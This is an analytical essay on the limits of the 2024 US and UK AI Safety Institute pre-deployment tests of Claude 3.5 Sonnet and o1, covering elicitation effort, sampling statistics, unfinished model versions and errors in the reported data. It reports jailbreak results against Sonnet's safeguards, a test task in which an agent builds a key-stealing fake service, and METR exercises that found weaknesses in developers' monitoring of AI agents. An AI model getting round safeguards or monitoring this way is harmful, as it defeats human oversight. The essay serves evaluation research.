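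US AISI put in more work in two domains. For MLAgentBench, it gave the agents much fuller instructions, along with scripts for checking the format of a submission, so that they wasted fewer steps working out the task. In biology, it read the logs of trial runs and adjusted the tools to prevent common errors.

Staff disclosed most of what they left out. UK AISI used one type of agent on its hacking tasks, a simple loop of prompt, command and output, and did not specialise it for individual tasks. It noted in the o1 report that other existing designs might draw out more capability. It also kept its prompts deliberately bare. In one example, it gave the model an address, said that the flag was there and asked whether the model could find it. When a public challenge came with fuller instructions for human players, UK AISI cut them down to match. This kept the tasks difficult, but somebody with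 a real target would tell the model everything they knew about it.

There was less manual work in the second round. For Sonnet, UK AISI staff tried hints and corrections on three failed tasks. They also read some attempts at a data-cleaning task closely and noticed that the model tended to submit a plausible program without first trying it on a sample of the data. The o1 report describes no such work on o1 itself, and UK AISI wrote that more manual probing would have given more insight. The second round added the expert review of hacking transcripts, which helped to interpret the attempts but, as far as the report shows, did not lead to better ones.

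In October 2024, UK AISI listed further training of the models among the kinds of access that good tests need, but neither report describes any. The list also included a version trained only to be helpful, which US AISI had for Sonnet. US AISI used it to grade answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might have refused to grade them. Nothing in the report indicates that the hacking or biology tests used this version. If the ordinary Sonnet refused some hacking tasks, those refusals would have counted as failures, and the institutes do not give the number of refusals.

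Both reports also state that the tests cost significantly less than paying a human to do the same tasks, and that some in the Sonnet round cost far less. The institutes don't say how much they spent, but they acknowledge that the scores may understate what a user with a bigger budget could get.

The length of access is still not public. In UK AISI's tiers, Sonnet's hacking tests reached into the manual second tier because of the hints, while o1's look like the automated first tier alone, with a second full run. Based on the durations UK AISI gave, this testing would fit within a few weeks at most, though that is only an inference.

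UK AISI wrote that, given the time constraints, it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities for o1". This statement appears in the part on hacking, but most of the reasons behind it also apply to the other domains.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A model that finds the flag has almost certainly broken in. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have had a poor agent, a vague prompt, too few steps or bad luck. This is why a test score is only a lower bound on the capability ceiling. (A high score can mislead too, for instance if the model saw the answers in training, but that is a separate problem.)

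Bad luck alone can hide a good deal. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success is then

- 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% in ten attempts
- 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% in a hundred attempts

An attacker who could afford a hundred attempts would usually succeed at a task that a test with ten attempts would usually record as a failure. That difference in effort is realistic, because if an expert charged $200 for the job and each attempt cost $2 (invented figures, since the institutes give none), a hundred attempts would cost no more than the expert.

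o1 failed all ten attempts at 22 of the 40 Cybench challenges. A model with success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which drops to 5% when p is about 26%. At the usual 5% significance level, ten failures in ten attempts therefore do not rule out a success rate of one in four.

This argument applies only when the user can recognise a success and failed attempts do the user little harm. An attacker looking for a weakness in a program on their own computer can try a thousand times without anyone noticing, but one on a live network may lose access after the first clumsy attempt. In that case, even a ten-attempt score may be too high.

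The formula also needs the success rate for one particular task, not an average over many. If a model averages 2% because it always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest, a hundred attempts add nothing. The safeguard results show this problem. On UK AISI's private set of requests about crime, its attack got Sonnet to comply with 71.8% on a single try. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, five tries would have raised that to 99.8%. The actual figure was 85.3%, so Sonnet must have refused some requests nearly every time.

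How much a model's failure on a test should reassure us depends on the probability, d, that the test would find the capability if the model had it. If the test never gives a false alarm, a failure multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1 − d. The odds fall to a twentieth of what they were if d is 95%, but only halve if d is 50%. In the second case, someone who began with even odds should still think there is a one-in-three chance that the model has the capability. The complaint about short access amounts to saying that d was low, and the institutes did not estimate d for any of their tests.

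### Where more effort raised the scores

The clearest evidence is the gap between the models' results with one attempt and with ten. US AISI and UK AISI measured this gap for both models in the second round, when the released version of Sonnet served as a reference model.

| Test | o1, one attempt | o1, ten attempts | Sonnet, one attempt | Sonnet, ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench hacking tasks (US AISI) | 34.5% | 45% | 29.8% | 35% |
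| MLAgentBench (US AISI) | 48% | 81% | 49% | 73% |
| Software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks under an hour (UK AISI) | 55% | 84% | 58% | 81% |
| The same, an hour or longer (UK AISI) | 12% | 50% | 22% | 50% |

On MLAgentBench, the ten-attempt figure is the model's best score on each task, averaged across tasks. In the other rows, it is the share of tasks the model solved at least once. The models got only three attempts at one group of UK AISI's shorter tasks. The last row covers only three kinds of task, so its numbers are rough.

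Counting the best of several runs instead of the average raises scores moderately on Cybench, where a model tends to solve a challenge nearly every time or never, and by much more on the machine-learning tasks, where results vary a lot from run to run. The findings at the start of the software chapter give o1's average of 48% but leave out its best-run score of 81%. The higher figure is closer to real use, because a developer using o1 to improve a model would probably run it several times and keep the best result. US AISI picked the best run using the same data it used for scoring, which inflates the result, but it judged this bias to be much smaller than the measurement error.

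Voting, which means taking the most frequent answer from many runs, is another easy way to raise a score, and it works even when the user cannot check the answers. Suppose a model picks the right option 45% of the time and spreads its other guesses over several wrong ones. Over 20 runs, the right option will usually be the most frequent. If the model picks one wrong option more often than the right one, voting lowers the score. US AISI used voting to bring o1 up to the level of the human experts on the cloning questions, although there were only 33 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points.

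US AISI did not try voting on the 600 DNA and protein sequence questions because of the cost. At 20 runs per question, each model would have needed 12,000 runs, compared with 660 for cloning. o1 was already close to the experts on the sequence questions without voting, so this was a likely place for voting to take it past them. The limited budget may therefore have hidden a result that would have mattered to readers, and the missing test needed only money and computer time.

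UK AISI also found two faults in its own setup after the full run of the Sonnet hacking tests. Changes to its testing infrastructure were making its Python tool time out, and the agent was not handling the target machine's name properly. US AISI and UK AISI report that fixing these faults improved performance, but do not say by how much, and suggest that further improvements might be possible. Any faults that staff missed would also have lowered the scores.

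On Cybench, o1 did no better than the best reference model at solving challenges in a few messages. But as the message count rose towards the limit of 100, o1 kept solving new challenges after the other models had levelled off. The limit therefore probably prevented o1 from solving some challenges, and the report does not show where o1 would have levelled off.

The institutes also got slightly better results from Sonnet in the second round, after another month of work. It solved 14 Cybench challenges, up from 13, and 46% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, up from 36%, which is also a gain of about one task. Results changed far more on Delulu, the hardest challenge that any model solved, if the human teams' times are a fair guide. In the first round, none of the four models solved it more than twice in ten attempts. In the second, one of those four solved it nine times in ten, and o1 solved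 it every time.

Chance is unlikely to explain that jump. US AISI may have improved the agent or fixed a fault in the challenge. If the model that improved was the upgraded Sonnet, the released version may also have been better at the task than the earlier one. The o1 report does not explain the jump. At least on this challenge, the first round's low scores seem to have been a poor guide to what a model on the market could do.

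### Where more effort made little difference

US AISI found that limiting Sonnet to 50 messages per Cybench attempt instead of 100 would have lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point. It took this as a sign that going beyond 100 would have a modest effect. The inference is reasonable for that agent, because most of Sonnet's successes came early in an attempt. But the check cannot rule out that a better agent would use the extra messages better.

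The machine-learning tasks gave similar evidence. In the first round, the models used an average of 37 to 40 of the 60 messages allowed per attempt, so the limit usually wasn't what stopped them. In the second round, US AISI raised the limit to 100 messages, and Sonnet's average score fell from 57% to 49%. The drop is within measurement error, and US AISI had also introduced a two-hour cap on tool running time, so the extra messages probably did no harm. There is also no sign that they helped.

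The hints that UK AISI gave Sonnet are better evidence, because staff supplied information that no automated agent would have had, and Sonnet still failed all three tasks. If Sonnet had been close to solving them, this much help should have been enough. Three tasks is a small sample, and UK AISI does not say how many hours staff spent on them, but the result makes it less likely that a slightly better prompt would have changed much at that level of difficulty.

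o1's results on Cybench also suggest that bad luck hid few of the challenges it could solve. If o1 could occasionally solve many of the 22 challenges it failed, it should have solved some similar challenges exactly once in ten attempts. It did so for only two. Ecologists estimate how many new species they will find in their next sample by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. The same rule gives 2/10, or 0.2, newly solved challenges on an eleventh attempt. The expected number can only fall after that, so ten more attempts with the same agent would probably have added at most two challenges, raising o1's score from 45% to about 50%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two challenges. It also accounts only for luck, and a better agent or a higher message limit might have added more.

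More effort could have changed the safeguards results least, because UK AISI's main attack already got the upgraded Sonnet to comply with nearly 98% of harmful requests within five tries. On one try, it got compliance with 77.8%, compared with 98.7% on the previous Sonnet, for which it was written. Better defences may explain part of that 21-point drop, but UK AISI pointed out that an attack always does best against the model it was designed for. Tuning the attack to the upgraded model would probably have closed some of the gap.

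The attack did not make the model noticeably less able, either. Sonnet's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it.

One public method was less successful. In an exploratory test with different requests, it got the upgraded Sonnet to comply with only 19% of them in up to 20 tries, down from 53% for the previous Sonnet. A tester who had tried only that method could have concluded that the upgraded model's safeguards were much stronger. Jailbreak tests, like capability tests, are one-sided, since they can show that a safeguard fails but not that it holds. The institutes got an informative result because the safeguards were weak. US AISI noted that time spent developing jailbreaks would matter more as safeguards became harder to get round, so a method that was good enough for Sonnet might have missed serious flaws in a better-protected model.

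### METR's tests of the same two models

METR also tested both models, and it put more work into the agent than the government testers did. With an agent tuned to o1, it raised the model's performance to roughly the level that people reach in two hours. It published its findings on 31 January 2025, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*.

For comparison, o1 solved 12% of UK AISI's tasks of an hour or more on a single attempt. The two results are on different scales, since METR used its own tasks and compared the model with people working under time limits. But many of UK AISI's tasks came from METR, so both tested similar skills. Like UK AISI, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, so improvements in the released model can't explain METR's higher result. The most likely reason is the agent.

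METR's result is the strongest public evidence that modest effort hid some of what the models could do. UK AISI had written that it tested one kind of agent and did not specialise it, and the result suggests that this mattered a good deal for o1. It probably mattered less for Sonnet, because the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models in the first round. That would also help explain why o1 looked only level with Sonnet in December.

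METR published 57 days after o1's release and 101 days after Sonnet's. Once a model is released, anyone can keep testing the public version for as long as they can pay for it, so the short access period limited only the work done before release. The institutes could have continued testing the released models, as they had planned for Sonnet.

### How outside access has changed since 2024

Neither institute seems to have published a follow-up devoted to Sonnet. The closest is the o1 report, which used the released Sonnet as a reference model and found that it scored slightly higher than before on both sets of hacking tasks. The institutes had said that monitoring a released model under realistic conditions would lead to firmer conclusions, but the rerun of Sonnet included no such monitoring.

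Press reports in 2025 described developers giving testers less time before release. A shorter window does not necessarily weaken a test, because staff can prepare agents and tasks in advance and reuse them from one model to the next. But they cannot search in advance for the prompts and tools that suit a particular new model, and METR's experience with o1 suggests that a good part of the performance gain comes from that search.

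Outsiders also began using their access to judge risk. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a big step forward because it addressed how far that model, or ones soon to follow, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR made the same kind of assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November. The institutes had ruled out such judgements in their 2024 disclaimers.

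By 2026, METR was also testing the companies' internal defences. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes a March report that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, found a number of weaknesses.

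In both cases METR published the length of the exercise and the number of people involved, which the two institutes had left out in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the institutes had tested, evidently accepted this. These exercises tested monitoring rather than what a model can do, but a list of weaknesses has the same limits as a test score. It proves that those weaknesses exist, but how reassuring a short list would be depends on how hard the testers looked.

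In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In principle this would remove the main constraint of the 2024 tests, because embedded evaluators could follow a model through its development instead of fitting all their work into the weeks before launch. It would also partly address METR's objection that tests just before release come too late.

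The effect of the pledges so far is less clear. The exercise at OpenAI was published in October, a month after the pledges, but they may not have prompted it, since METR had already done much the same at Anthropic in the spring. In October and early November, METR also published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had been reviewing such documents since 2025. METR's listed posts up to 5 November 2026 include no announcement of a standing placement at either company.

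Deeper access creates security risks for developers, which may explain some of their caution. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a tester permanently based at a developer, or with access to an unreleased model that has its safeguards switched off, would be a far more attractive target than the institutes were in 2024.

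## Did it matter that the models were unfinished?

The 2024 tests were also limited because Anthropic and OpenAI could still change the models afterwards, which more testing time would not have prevented. This probably made little difference for Sonnet. But the version of o1 that the institutes received had known faults. At least one result is hard to explain without those faults, and they weaken the finding that o1 performed about as well as models already on the market.

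### Which versions the institutes tested

The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. A malformed request fails and can use up one of a limited number of messages. The institutes adjusted their prompts and gave their agents simple ways to recover from errors. The published scores are for o1 with these changes, and the institutes do not report its earlier scores or say how many faults remained.

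The institutes also don't say which of the public model's mitigations were missing.

US AISI and UK AISI disclose far less about Sonnet. They call it only a "pre-deployment version" and don't say whether its safeguards were complete.

Neither report is consistent about which model was tested. The o1 report describes an "early version" in its section on limitations, but its list of evaluated models has "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", the day of the public launch. The tested model lacked some of the public model's mitigations, so the second description cannot be literally true. It is probably loose wording for "a version of the model that came out on 5 December". Still, the institutes give a dated identifier for all four reference models in that list and none for o1.

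The Sonnet report does give an identifier, but it belongs to the public model, so the same name refers to both the version tested and the version Anthropic released. The sentence that should have specified exactly which model was tested also gives a mistaken release date of 10 October.

The version of Sonnet the institutes tested was probably close to the released one, which did only slightly better on the hacking tasks a month later. The institutes did not repeat the safeguard tests, so the two versions can't be compared on those.

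### The Bugged Tools result

The clearest sign that something was wrong with the tested o1 comes from Bugged Tools, a group of tasks that UK AISI took from OpenAI's public collection of tests. The model has to answer questions using tools that may be faulty, and if a tool is faulty, it has to respond correctly to the fault instead. UK AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the 1,000 variants.

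o1 succeeded on 24% of single attempts. The older o1-preview succeeded on 73%, the upgraded Sonnet on 72% and its predecessor on 60%. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so bad luck cannot explain a gap of 49 points.

o1's trouble with tool calls is an obvious possible cause, but it did not hurt the model equally on every task. The table compares the two OpenAI models on some of UK AISI's other general reasoning tasks.

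| Task | o1, one attempt | o1-preview, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bugged Tools | 24% | 73% |
| Finding the mistake in a record of an agent's actions | 40% | 80% |
| Working out whether an activity is profitable | 57% | 70% |
| Answering questions from saved websites and papers | 73% | 54% |
| GAIA, level 1 (questions for an AI assistant, often needing the web) | 50% | 44% |
| GAIA, level 2 | 44% | 33% |

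o1 beat o1-preview on several tasks that also depend on tools, so after the patches it could evidently use them. A clumsy request may matter less in a long search, where the agent can try again, than in a task about judging whether a tool works. If o1's own malformed request produced an error, o1 might reasonably have blamed the tool. That is speculation, though, and the institutes offer no explanation.

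The ten-attempt scores also indicate that something about particular variants made o1 fail them repeatedly. If o1 had a 24% chance on every variant, ten independent attempts would have produced at least one success on 1 − 0.76^10, or about 94% of them. The actual figure was 64%, so o1 failed all ten attempts on more than a third of the variants, where chance alone would predict about 6%. Random formatting errors would not produce this pattern.

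That could be a real weakness, such as a habit of trusting whatever a tool returned. Or o1 may have noticed the faults but reported them in the wrong format every time, which is the kind of problem a developer fixes before launch. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but reading a few dozen transcripts from the roughly 7,600 attempts o1 failed, out of 10,000, would probably have settled the question. UK AISI wrote that it had not inspected every attempt at its shorter tasks, and that some might have failed only because of formatting.

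o1's unfinished state is the more likely cause of its poor result. o1-preview, from the same family, did well, and it would be odd for its successor to lose the ability to notice a broken tool. OpenAI also found that o1 did worse than o1-preview on its own hacking tests, and attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. That skill matters a lot in a task with an unusual rule about what to do when a tool fails. Testing the released o1 with the same agent would give a firmer answer, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

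Some of o1's apparent faults may also have come from a mismatch with the testers' software. OpenAI reports that even after tailoring its agent, METR judged about 70% of o1's remaining failures to be probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR also lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had trained the model on. OpenAI could have fixed such a mismatch by sharing the formats. The institutes do not say whether they had this information.

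### What the faults do to the comparison

Bugged Tools affects the overall comparison less than o1's 49-point deficit to o1-preview there suggests. UK AISI averaged its shorter tasks over 14 groups, so that deficit lowers o1's average by 3.5 points. This is most of the difference between o1's 55% and o1-preview's 60%. Without Bugged Tools, o1 would have 58%, o1-preview 60% and the upgraded Sonnet 57%. The standard errors are seven or eight points, so the three models are level with or without that group.

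With ten attempts, o1 led o1-preview by 84% to 80%, or by 85% to 78% without Bugged Tools. This lead is also within the margin of error, but it suggests that o1 lost more than o1-preview to erratic failures, which repeated attempts hide.

A similar pattern appears in one of US AISI's machine-learning tasks, where the agent has to improve a program that classifies rows of a table. o1-preview scored close to 59% in nearly every run. o1 averaged 50% with a much wider spread, which is about what nine ordinary runs and one zero would produce. US AISI gave a zero to any run that submitted nothing. The figures for GPT-4o, a finished model, would fit two zeros, so a zero does not prove that a model is unfinished.

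The more serious problem is that the institutes compared an unfinished o1 with finished models. Faults in the early version may have lowered its scores on other tasks by five or ten points without producing a result as conspicuous as the one on Bugged Tools. The institutes' finding that o1 was largely on par with the reference models is best read as applying to that early version, and the public version may well have been ahead.

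### The two directions of error

A lower bound on the tested version's abilities also applies to the public model only if the public model is at least as capable. That is usually a safe assumption, since developers spend the last weeks before release fixing faults. But it can be wrong if a company shrinks the model to make it cheaper to run or trains it to refuse more requests.

Missing mitigations work differently. In the system card for o1, OpenAI lists measures at three levels:

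- In the model, it filtered harmful material out of the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests.
- Around the model, it ran classifiers that warn users or block unsafe use.
- For accounts, it monitored use and suspended people who misused the service.

The institutes' version may have lacked measures at any of these levels, so testing its refusals would have revealed little about the public o1. That is a good reason for leaving safeguards out of the second round, although the institutes do not mention it.

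Weaker mitigations can be an advantage in capability tests. A model that refuses less will attempt more of the hacking tasks, so its scores come closer to what an attacker could get after bypassing the refusals. A fully protected o1 might have scored lower on the same tasks without being any less capable. The missing mitigations may therefore have raised o1's scores, but the tool faults, which lowered them, probably had a larger effect, because the institutes reported problems with the tools and none with refusals.

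OpenAI was cautious in its own assessment. Its safety advisers gave o1 the same risk ratings after mitigations as before, in effect assuming that the mitigations might fail.

The Sonnet safeguard results are harder to apply to the public model, because Anthropic could have strengthened its defences between the test and the release. If it did, the published compliance rates are too high. But UK AISI's main attack beat the tested version so easily that only a large change before release would have made the finding obsolete.

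### OpenAI's own numbers

OpenAI's system card does not give a clearer picture of the finished o1. In it, OpenAI describes the o1 in its dangerous-capability tests as "a near-final, post-mitigation model" and warns that figures for the production version may vary. Outside testers worked with various snapshots between October and early December, and the institutes tested "a version of the o1 model".

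It is unclear whether the institutes tested the same version as OpenAI. OpenAI counts a model as post-mitigation once it has the safety training needed for launch, so a model with that training but without the surrounding classifiers would fit the descriptions of both versions.

The two sets of hacking results also conflict. In OpenAI's tests, which allowed 12 attempts at each task, o1 solved 13% of professional-level challenges and o1-preview solved 16%. At college level, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview 25%. In US AISI's tests on Cybench, which is also professional level, o1 beat o1-preview by 45% to 35%. The tasks, the agents and possibly the model versions differed, and outsiders can't tell which of these differences reversed the order.

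Some of OpenAI's readers noticed the low scores at once. In an exchange that Mowshowitz collected, Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, asked what OpenAI had done to make o1 worse than its own preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". He added that such tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

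That defence doesn't work for safety tests. Testing a weaker version hurts only the company when it wants to advertise a model, but it can hide dangers when the company wants to certify that the model is safe. Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a "medium" rating in more areas than OpenAI gave it, though he would have been surprised by a "high" one.

Even he got one version wrong, assuming from METR's strong results that METR had tested the final o1. OpenAI states in its system card that METR had an earlier checkpoint. The institutes did better than OpenAI here, since they at least disclosed the faults of the version they tested.

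### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

No one has published results from the same test on both an early and a finished o1. The best evidence on how much results can differ between versions of a model comes from 2026, when UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

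In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the whole attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the attack in six of ten runs. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, while the earlier checkpoint had never finished it.

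Ten runs per version is a small sample. Nine of the twenty runs succeeded, and if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one a lead at least this large a little under one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes chance a less likely explanation, but the runs alone do not prove a large difference.

Other tests also suggest a gap between the early Mythos checkpoint and the later version that Anthropic gave to its partners. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. It puts the partner version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, and the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so the two Mythos versions were four or five months of ordinary progress apart.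 The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months for the partner version, and the index includes UK AISI's own simulations.

The two Mythos versions also caused the kind of confusion that could arise with o1. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, as often as the early Mythos, and sceptics cited similar results to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI concluded that the sceptics were not necessarily wrong, because they were describing the earlier version. Likewise, anyone who read in December 2024 that o1 was about level with its rivals was reading about an earlier version of o1.

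The size of the gap between the two Mythos versions can't be applied to o1. The early Mythos had no reported trouble with tools, and both versions were far more capable than any model available in 2024. But UK AISI's May 2026 conclusion was about models generally: later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates.

### How later reports identify the version

Government testers have since become somewhat clearer about which version they tested, mainly when the model is already public. According to *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, by the digital-policy project CADE, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including R1 and its later update, R1-0528. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* also gives the month of the DeepSeek V4 test, April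 2026.

Public models are easy to identify because developers give them names that anyone can look up. Unreleased models are identified less consistently. In November 2025, UK AISI described one of the models in an alignment study as "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5" but did not say which snapshot it was. In April 2026, it did not state which checkpoint of Mythos Preview it had tested. Readers learned from a report a month later that a newer checkpoint existed, but that report has no identifier either.

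An internal checkpoint name would mean little to outsiders. It would help more if the institute and the developer stated, after release, whether the public version was the one tested and, if not, what had changed. Epoch AI had to make up its own labels, "Early" and "April", to distinguish the two sets of results for Mythos Preview.

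## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

The scores support broad conclusions, for example that o1 had no large general lead over models already on the market, but they are too rough to rank the leading models. The institutes' error bars cover only one source of error, the choice of tasks. On some tests, the settings the institutes chose affected scores at least as much, and both reports contain mistakes in their numbers.

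### What the error bars cover

The error bars show one standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance. The institutes took each model's score on every task, calculated the standard deviation of those scores and divided it by the square root of the number of tasks, N (or of N − 1, in the o1 report). For Pass@10 a task counts as either 1 or 0, so a model that solves a share p of the tasks has a standard error of

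√(p(1 − p) / (N − 1))

o1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench challenges, so p is 0.45 and the error is 8.0 percentage points, the figure US AISI printed.

The margin of error shows how much a score might have changed with a different set of similar tasks. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge in the Sonnet report that it mostly leaves out randomness in the testing itself. In one UK AISI task, the agent had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals users' access keys. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in six of ten attempts in the second round, which UK AISI reported as 60% ± 0% because a group with only one task has no variation between tasks. Chance alone would give ten such attempts an error of about 15 points. The same model had scored 20% in the first round.

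The error bars also leave out the effect of the agent design. US AISI and UK AISI state this in the o1 report, but the Sonnet report's section on uncertainty has no such warning.

The institutes had direct evidence that a tester's choices could affect scores more than sampling error does. In October and November 2024, they and Singapore's institute ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, prepared for a meeting on 20 November, the day after the Sonnet report came out. On school mathematics problems, the three scores at first differed by more than five points. The teams traced the gap to how they extracted answers from the model's output and how much text they let it write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

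UK AISI scored the model at 73.3 on a reading test and US AISI scored it at 82.7, each with a stated error of less than half a point. US AISI had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time on its prompts. The gap is almost twenty times its sampling error. Agent tests involve many more choices, including those about tools, message limits and recovery from errors, so the Sonnet and o1 scores probably have at least as much uncertainty beyond sampling error.

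### The Cybench comparison, worked through

o1 solved 18 Cybench challenges (45%), while the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%). The simplest comparison treats the two scores as independent samples, with errors of 8.0 and 7.6 points. The error of the difference is then

√(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11 points

The gap of 10 points is smaller than its own error, so on this reading the test found nothing.

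That comparison is too pessimistic, because all the models attempted the same challenges. All five solved the same 11 at least once, and none solved any of another 22. The models differed only on the remaining seven. o1 solved all seven, and the two best reference models solved three each. Compared with either of them, o1 solved four more challenges and missed none that the other model solved.

A sign test gives the probability of a result this lopsided if o1 and its rival were equally good. Each challenge that only one of them solved would then be like a coin toss, so the chance of o1 winning all four would be (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. The rival winning all four would be just as lopsided, so the two-sided probability is 2/16, or 0.125.

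By convention, researchers call a difference significant when that probability is below 5%. To reach that threshold with no losses, o1 would have needed to solve six extra challenges (2/64, or about 3%), a lead of 15 points. Cybench therefore had little power to detect anything but a large improvement.

The result is also slightly fragile, because o1 solved one of its four extra challenges, noisy-crc, in only one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Without that success, the count would be three to nil and the probability would be 0.25.

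The evidence about individual challenges can be much stronger than the evidence about averages. o1 solved a cryptography challenge called Permuted in all ten attempts, while the four reference models never solved it in 80 attempts across the two rounds. Luck cannot explain that difference, so with this agent o1 had a skill the others lacked.

How far the skill extends is less certain. The institutes said o1 stood out in cryptography, but they picked that category after seeing the results, and it has only 15 challenges. In the Sonnet report, US AISI called its own breakdown by category very noisy.

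### The same models a month apart

Several models were tested in both rounds, which gives a rough check on whether the scores repeat. The table shows US AISI's results by month of publication. The Cybench figures are for single attempts. The MLAgentBench figures cover the eight machine-learning tasks with results in both reports, so the November averages differ slightly from the published ones.

| Model | Cybench, November | Cybench, December | MLAgentBench, November | MLAgentBench, December |
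| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded Sonnet | 26.5% | 29.8% | 57.8% | 48.6% |
| June Sonnet | 25.3% | 26.2% | 44.1% | 30.0% |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 25.8% | not tested | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 21.0% | 31.0% | 23.6% |

On Cybench the limits stayed the same, at ten attempts of up to 100 messages, and no model's score changed by more than about three points. The upgraded Sonnet's Pass@10 score rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one challenge. These changes are well within the error bars of five to seven points on single-attempt scores. This is expected, because those error bars include the variation from using a different set of tasks, and the tasks had not changed.

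MLAgentBench scores were less stable. Between the rounds, US AISI allowed more attempts and messages but capped tool time at two hours per attempt. The June Sonnet's published average fell from 46.2% to 30.0%, almost twice as much as the upgraded Sonnet's average fell.

A missing task explains only two points of the 16-point difference. US AISI describes nine tasks in the o1 report but lists results for only eight, and the reported average matches the mean of those eight. The missing task is predicting house prices. Dropping it from the November results lowers the June Sonnet's score to 44.1%.

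The cap on tool time is a more likely cause. In the first round, the June Sonnet's attempts used an average of 89 minutes of tool time, the upgraded Sonnet's 73 and GPT-4o's 59. Their scores on the eight common tasks then fell by 14, 9 and 7 points respectively, so the models that had used more time lost more points. Three models are too few to confirm this, though, and chance also played a part. On a task about making a language model run faster, the June Sonnet's score fell from 47% to 3%, which accounted for more than a third of its total fall. The 47% came from five attempts and had an error of 22 points.

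The order of the models was more stable than their scores. The upgraded Sonnet beat the June version on six of nine tasks in November and on six of eight in December, and GPT-4o had the lowest average both times. But Sonnet and o1 were level at machine learning under the December settings, so Sonnet's published 57% and o1's 48% don't show that o1 was clearly worse.

UK AISI's software and reasoning tasks showed a similar pattern. The upgraded Sonnet scored 72% in both rounds on the largest group of tasks, which had at least 1,000 runs per round. The June Sonnet's score rose from 30% to 63% between rounds on a group with four variants and 30 runs.

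### Faults in the data

UK AISI said in the Sonnet report that it had not run some software and reasoning tasks the intended number of times. It had also labelled some runs ambiguously as "incomplete", so it may have counted a few technical failures as failures by the model. It believed it had fixed most of these problems.

The o1 report contains no such admission, but its run counts are inconsistent. UK AISI writes that it collected ten runs of every task outside one group. One set of software tasks has seven variants, which should give 70 runs, but the table lists 30.

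The treatment of near misses also varied. When an agent in the Sonnet round found a flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, UK AISI staff counted the attempt as a success. On the software tasks, staff did not read every transcript, so similar mistakes could have been scored as failures. In biology, US AISI marked o1 wrong for giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer key had 379. That is defensible, since the answer was wrong, but many of o1's errors on the rewritten questions were near misses like this one. Nearly all these faults would lower the scores.

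Other problems are visible only to someone who checks the arithmetic:

- Of o1's two published scores on apprentice-level hacking tasks, 46% and 36%, the second cannot come from the 13 tasks that the results mention. Five out of 14 would give it, and the first round had 14 such tasks. 36% is also o1's score for finding weaknesses at that level, so someone may have copied the wrong figure.
- UK AISI gives three models a score of 60% on three operating-system tasks, although a share of three tasks can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.
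- In the Sonnet report, GPT-4o's average on MLAgentBench is 22.5%, but the nine scores above it average 34.4%.
- The best reference model on the same benchmark has 48% in the summary and 46% in the table.

Most of these discrepancies look like the result of haste. For example, captions in the o1 report still refer to five attempts when there were ten. The apprentice-level discrepancy is about one task, so it affects only whether o1 tied with the upgraded Sonnet or came just behind it.

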